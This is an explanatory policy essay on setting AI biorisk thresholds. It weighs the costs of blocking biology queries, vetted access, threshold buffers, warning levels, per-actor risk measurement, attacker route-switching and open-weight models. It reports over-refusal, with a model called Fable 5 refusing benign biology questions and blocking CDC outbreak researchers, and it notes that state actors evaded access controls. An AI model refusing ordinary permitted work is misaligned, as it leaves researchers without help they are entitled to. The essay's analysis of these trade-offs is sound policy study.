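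### What a low threshold costs

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model, according to its paper *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months while it refined the safeguards.

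NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* reported that some users found Fable 5 wouldn't explain how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. A physician, Derya Unutmaz, posted a blocked question about unsolved problems in cancer research and gave up on the model. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 per cent in its tests. If those tests used similar requests before and after, Anthropic now considers most of what it had been blocking safe to answer. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

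Blocked requests can matter much more in an emergency. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) reports that Claude blocked requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. The harm from such a block depends on whether the researchers have another tool at hand, which a count of blocked requests doesn't show.

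*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes the problem as seen by a scientist whose laboratory answered the Nigerian government's call for a vaccine against Lassa fever. The scientist, who turned to three AI systems for guidance, accepts that safeguards are important and asks whether a model could recognise good intentions. A request alone often doesn't show the user's intentions. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information needed to make a biological weapon is also used to make a vaccine or an antidote.

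Another drawback is that people may stop heeding warnings. If a developer put safeguards on 50 models that each had exactly a 2 per cent chance of being above the threshold, about 49 of them would be below it. Each decision would be justified, but people who had seen one restriction after another with no sign of danger might ignore the warning that mattered. They might also move to a service with weaker safeguards. One person who complained about Fable 5 promoted a rival system as free and willing to answer, though a few angry posts don't show how common this is.

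### What a high threshold costs, and the case for vetted access

If the threshold is too high, attackers can use a dangerous model until somebody notices. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, with capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere. An attack would also hurt the researchers a high threshold is meant to spare. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told The Irish Times that a single "screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine for years. He also said that scientists have no consensus on how large the risk is, so his argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of it.

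Acting late can also mean acting in a hurry. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order over national security concerns, and Anthropic abruptly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that the episode showed how little is in place for making such decisions deliberately. It warns that a sudden advance in AI's biological ability could lead to a similarly improvised response, in a field where the danger is harder to measure than in cybersecurity.

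Vetted access is meant to reduce the burden of a low threshold by keeping strict safeguards for the public and relaxing them for people whose identity and work the developer has checked. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such programmes. Anthropic's offers life scientists several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards, and OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes plans to equip trusted public-interest institutions before a biological crisis. If vetting removed three-quarters of the burden of safeguards in the example, they would be justified once the chance of danger reached 0.5 per cent, instead of 2 per cent.

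Vetting would have helped the CDC researchers only if they had been approved before the outbreak. It may also help some scientists more than others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to build on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous materials, but a small university laboratory may find it harder to prove that it is legitimate. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) notes that biosecurity experts commonly recommend managed access for specialised biological AI tools as well, and considers how this would affect beneficial research.

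### How wide a buffer should be

A safety buffer is a margin below the threshold in which safeguards already apply. The *C*/*L* rule suggests how wide to make it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 on an invented scale, and tests measure its ability with a normally distributed error. If every level of ability seemed equally likely before testing, a developer should start safeguards at the scores listed below.

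| Standard deviation of the test's error | Start if 2% doubt is enough (*L* = 50) | Start if 20% doubt is enough (*L* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 50 | 56 |
| 10 points | 39 | 52 |
| 20 points | 19 | 43 |

An inaccurate test requires a wide buffer, which restricts many harmless models, so a company that dislikes such restrictions has a reason to pay for better tests. The table also helps explain why Anthropic gave up its fixed buffer in 2024. Nobody knew the size of the test error well enough to set one, and doubling that error from 10 to 20 points shifts the score at which safeguards start by about 20 points.

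A buffer must also allow for progress between tests, so developers need earlier signs of emerging abilities, which the Frontier Model Forum calls leading indicators. But a buffer offers little protection against a mistake about where the danger begins. If specialists had overlooked a route on which models become dangerous at 30, safeguards that started at 39 would still come too late.

### Warning levels for partial evidence

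In June 2026, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argued that thresholds defined by a finished weapon are biased towards the verdict "not crossed". Evaluators can conclude that a model hasn't crossed such a threshold by pointing to just one missing or uncertain stage, but to conclude that it has, they need evidence covering nearly the whole project, which they can't safely collect. This bias can arise even if everyone acts in good faith.

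Suppose a project has five stages, and evaluators are 80 per cent sure, independently for each stage, that a model gives enough help. They can then be only 33 per cent sure that it gives enough help at all five. If they go by what is more likely than not, they will judge the model to be below the threshold, even though it probably gives enough help at any single stage. Under the *C*/*L* rule, 33 per cent would be far more than enough to justify safeguards.

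The proposal keeps the existing thresholds as red lines and adds warning levels below them. Each level would depend on a measurement the company can make at a bottleneck, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model or how often a human has to correct the model. The company would commit in advance to the result that triggers more protection, and would have to justify any decision not to act on that result. Outsiders could follow the company's decisions more easily, and the company would have less room to explain away an unwelcome result.

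A company could also use warning levels to match its safeguards to the degree of doubt. Suppose monitoring costs 0.2 and prevents 40 per cent of a loss of 50, while broad blocking costs 5 and prevents 80 per cent. Considered separately, monitoring is worthwhile once the chance of danger reaches 1 per cent, and blocking once it reaches 12.5 per cent. The company could then start monitoring on weak evidence without shutting out researchers.

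Setting warnings at several stages produces more false alarms. If a harmless model has an independent 10 per cent chance of triggering the warning at each of five stages, it has a 41 per cent chance of triggering at least one. Somebody also has to decide which bottlenecks matter and how much help at each is too much. The proposal doesn't set these levels, and its author claims not to have the expertise to do so. Publishing the levels in detail would also be an information hazard.

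### Measuring the distance for each actor

A model can give one actor enough help to obtain a weapon while leaving another still far from able to do so. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno, an intern there, proposes measuring how far each actor is from that ability. He calls the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a given actor a gate, and the actor's resources and expertise a ladder. AI can add rungs to the ladder, but actors differ in which rungs they already have.

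Musheno would have evaluators specify or measure six things:

1. the harmful outcome and the threshold for it
2. the actor, and what that actor already has
3. which bottleneck becomes easier to pass with the model's help
4. how far the model speeds up, enlarges or hides the work, makes success more dependable, or lowers the skill it takes
5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical obstacles they still face
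6. whether the same ability also helps defenders

Suppose a novice lacks 50 units of know-how and 30 of materials, while a well-equipped laboratory lacks only 10 units of know-how. A model supplies 40 units of know-how to the novice and 10 to the laboratory. The novice gains four times as much but still lacks 10 units of know-how and 30 of materials, while the laboratory now has everything it needs. A developer who measured only improvement would worry about the novice instead of the laboratory.

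Musheno's examples from biology show why the fifth item matters. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet, but the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant effect on whether people completed the work. In 2026 researchers used AI to design viruses that kill bacteria, and 16 of the nearly 300 they tested were viable. That work required experts and extensive laboratory screening, so Musheno thinks it is weak evidence about novices but may be relevant to a capable insider or a well-resourced laboratory.

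The proposal describes what to measure more clearly than most company policies do, but it doesn't specify how much movement towards a gate should trigger safeguards. Musheno wants tests that compare novices, experts, organisations and states with and without a model. If each of these four comparisons cost as much as the $1.9 million laboratory trial, the total would be $7.6 million. Evaluators also couldn't recruit a hostile state's weapons programme, so they would have to rely on specialists' estimates for such actors.

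### Watching for the wrong attacker

Company thresholds can be criticized for focusing mainly on a lone novice with a virus. All six companies that the Frontier Model Forum compared in 2025 agreed on measuring how much AI helps people with little skill, and Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biology.

The misuse that companies have since found looks different. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases, discovered between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the work was associated with "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". According to KEYT, Anthropic identified about 35 potentially concerning research efforts over 30 days but couldn't be sure that any of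 the people involved intended harm. Organised groups use AI too. University of Cambridge research cited by the Irish Times found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for propaganda, combat operations and weapons engineering.

These cases don't show that novices are a minor danger, because established researchers who get around a company's regional restrictions may be easier to notice than a beginner asking scattered questions. Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors *and* states, and who were most worried about biology that could cause a pandemic. The survey supports the companies' focus on viruses more than their focus on individuals.

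The cases also complicate vetted access. A scientist in a state programme may have real qualifications and work at a real institution, so checking credentials alone might admit the people Anthropic's report describes. Bettelheim and Owens quote the company as saying it needs signals from accounts and institutions, and enough retained data to identify misuse.

### When attackers switch

Safeguards on one route may also lead attackers to switch to another. Suppose 100 attackers would each have a 40 per cent chance of success on route G with a model's help, and safeguards cut this to 5 per cent. Route H has no safeguards and a 30 per cent chance of success. The last column uses *C*/(*eL*), with *C* = 1 and *L* = 50 as before.

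| Attackers who switch from G to H | Successes | Share of harm prevented, if both do equal damage | Safeguards pay from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 88% | 2.3% |
| Half | 17.5 | 56% | 3.6% |
| All | 30 | 25% | 8% |

Switching makes the safeguards on G much less valuable, though they still help. But if a success on H does only a tenth as much damage as one on G, and everyone switches, the safeguards prevent 93 per cent of the harm, which is more than if nobody switched. A developer can therefore worry less about switching if it guards the most damaging routes first, which is another argument for a damage floor.

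Aum Shinrikyo worked on chemical and biological weapons at the same time, so at least some attackers pursue more than one option. Safeguards that cover a whole field leave attackers fewer routes to switch to than narrow safeguards do, but they also block more legitimate work, as Fable 5's did.

### Openly released models

Attackers can also take the same route with a different model. Steph Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and found them quite comparable in capability to the leading models. Once such a model is public, its developer can no longer enforce safety controls, and Guerra says many capable actors could obtain a version without them. Safeguards on a hosted model then prevent only the harm that people couldn't do with an open one.

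For the developer of an open model, *L* includes everything people may do with the copies after release, so a smaller chance of danger justifies holding the model back. But if an equally capable open model already exists, releasing another adds less harm.

Attackers need more than know-how, and the other barriers they face don't depend on which model they use. On the invented route B, novices with a capable model succeeded in 855 of 1,000 attempts. Cutting their chance of getting the materials from 0.90 to 0.30 would reduce the number of successes to 285, whether the advice came from a hosted model, an open one or a human expert.

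For this reason, RAND's August study combined safeguards on models with controls on materials, detection and response. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers and a record of each transfer. It also proposes more monitoring of wastewater and air for signs of an outbreak. CSET's *AI and Biorisk* adds that focusing on AI alone may distract from gaps in biosecurity that predate it.

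The United States has been slow to close some of these gaps. CSIS notes that an updated federal framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material was due in August 2025 and was still unfinished a year later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the White House had removed the entire staff of the office created to lead the response to a major outbreak.
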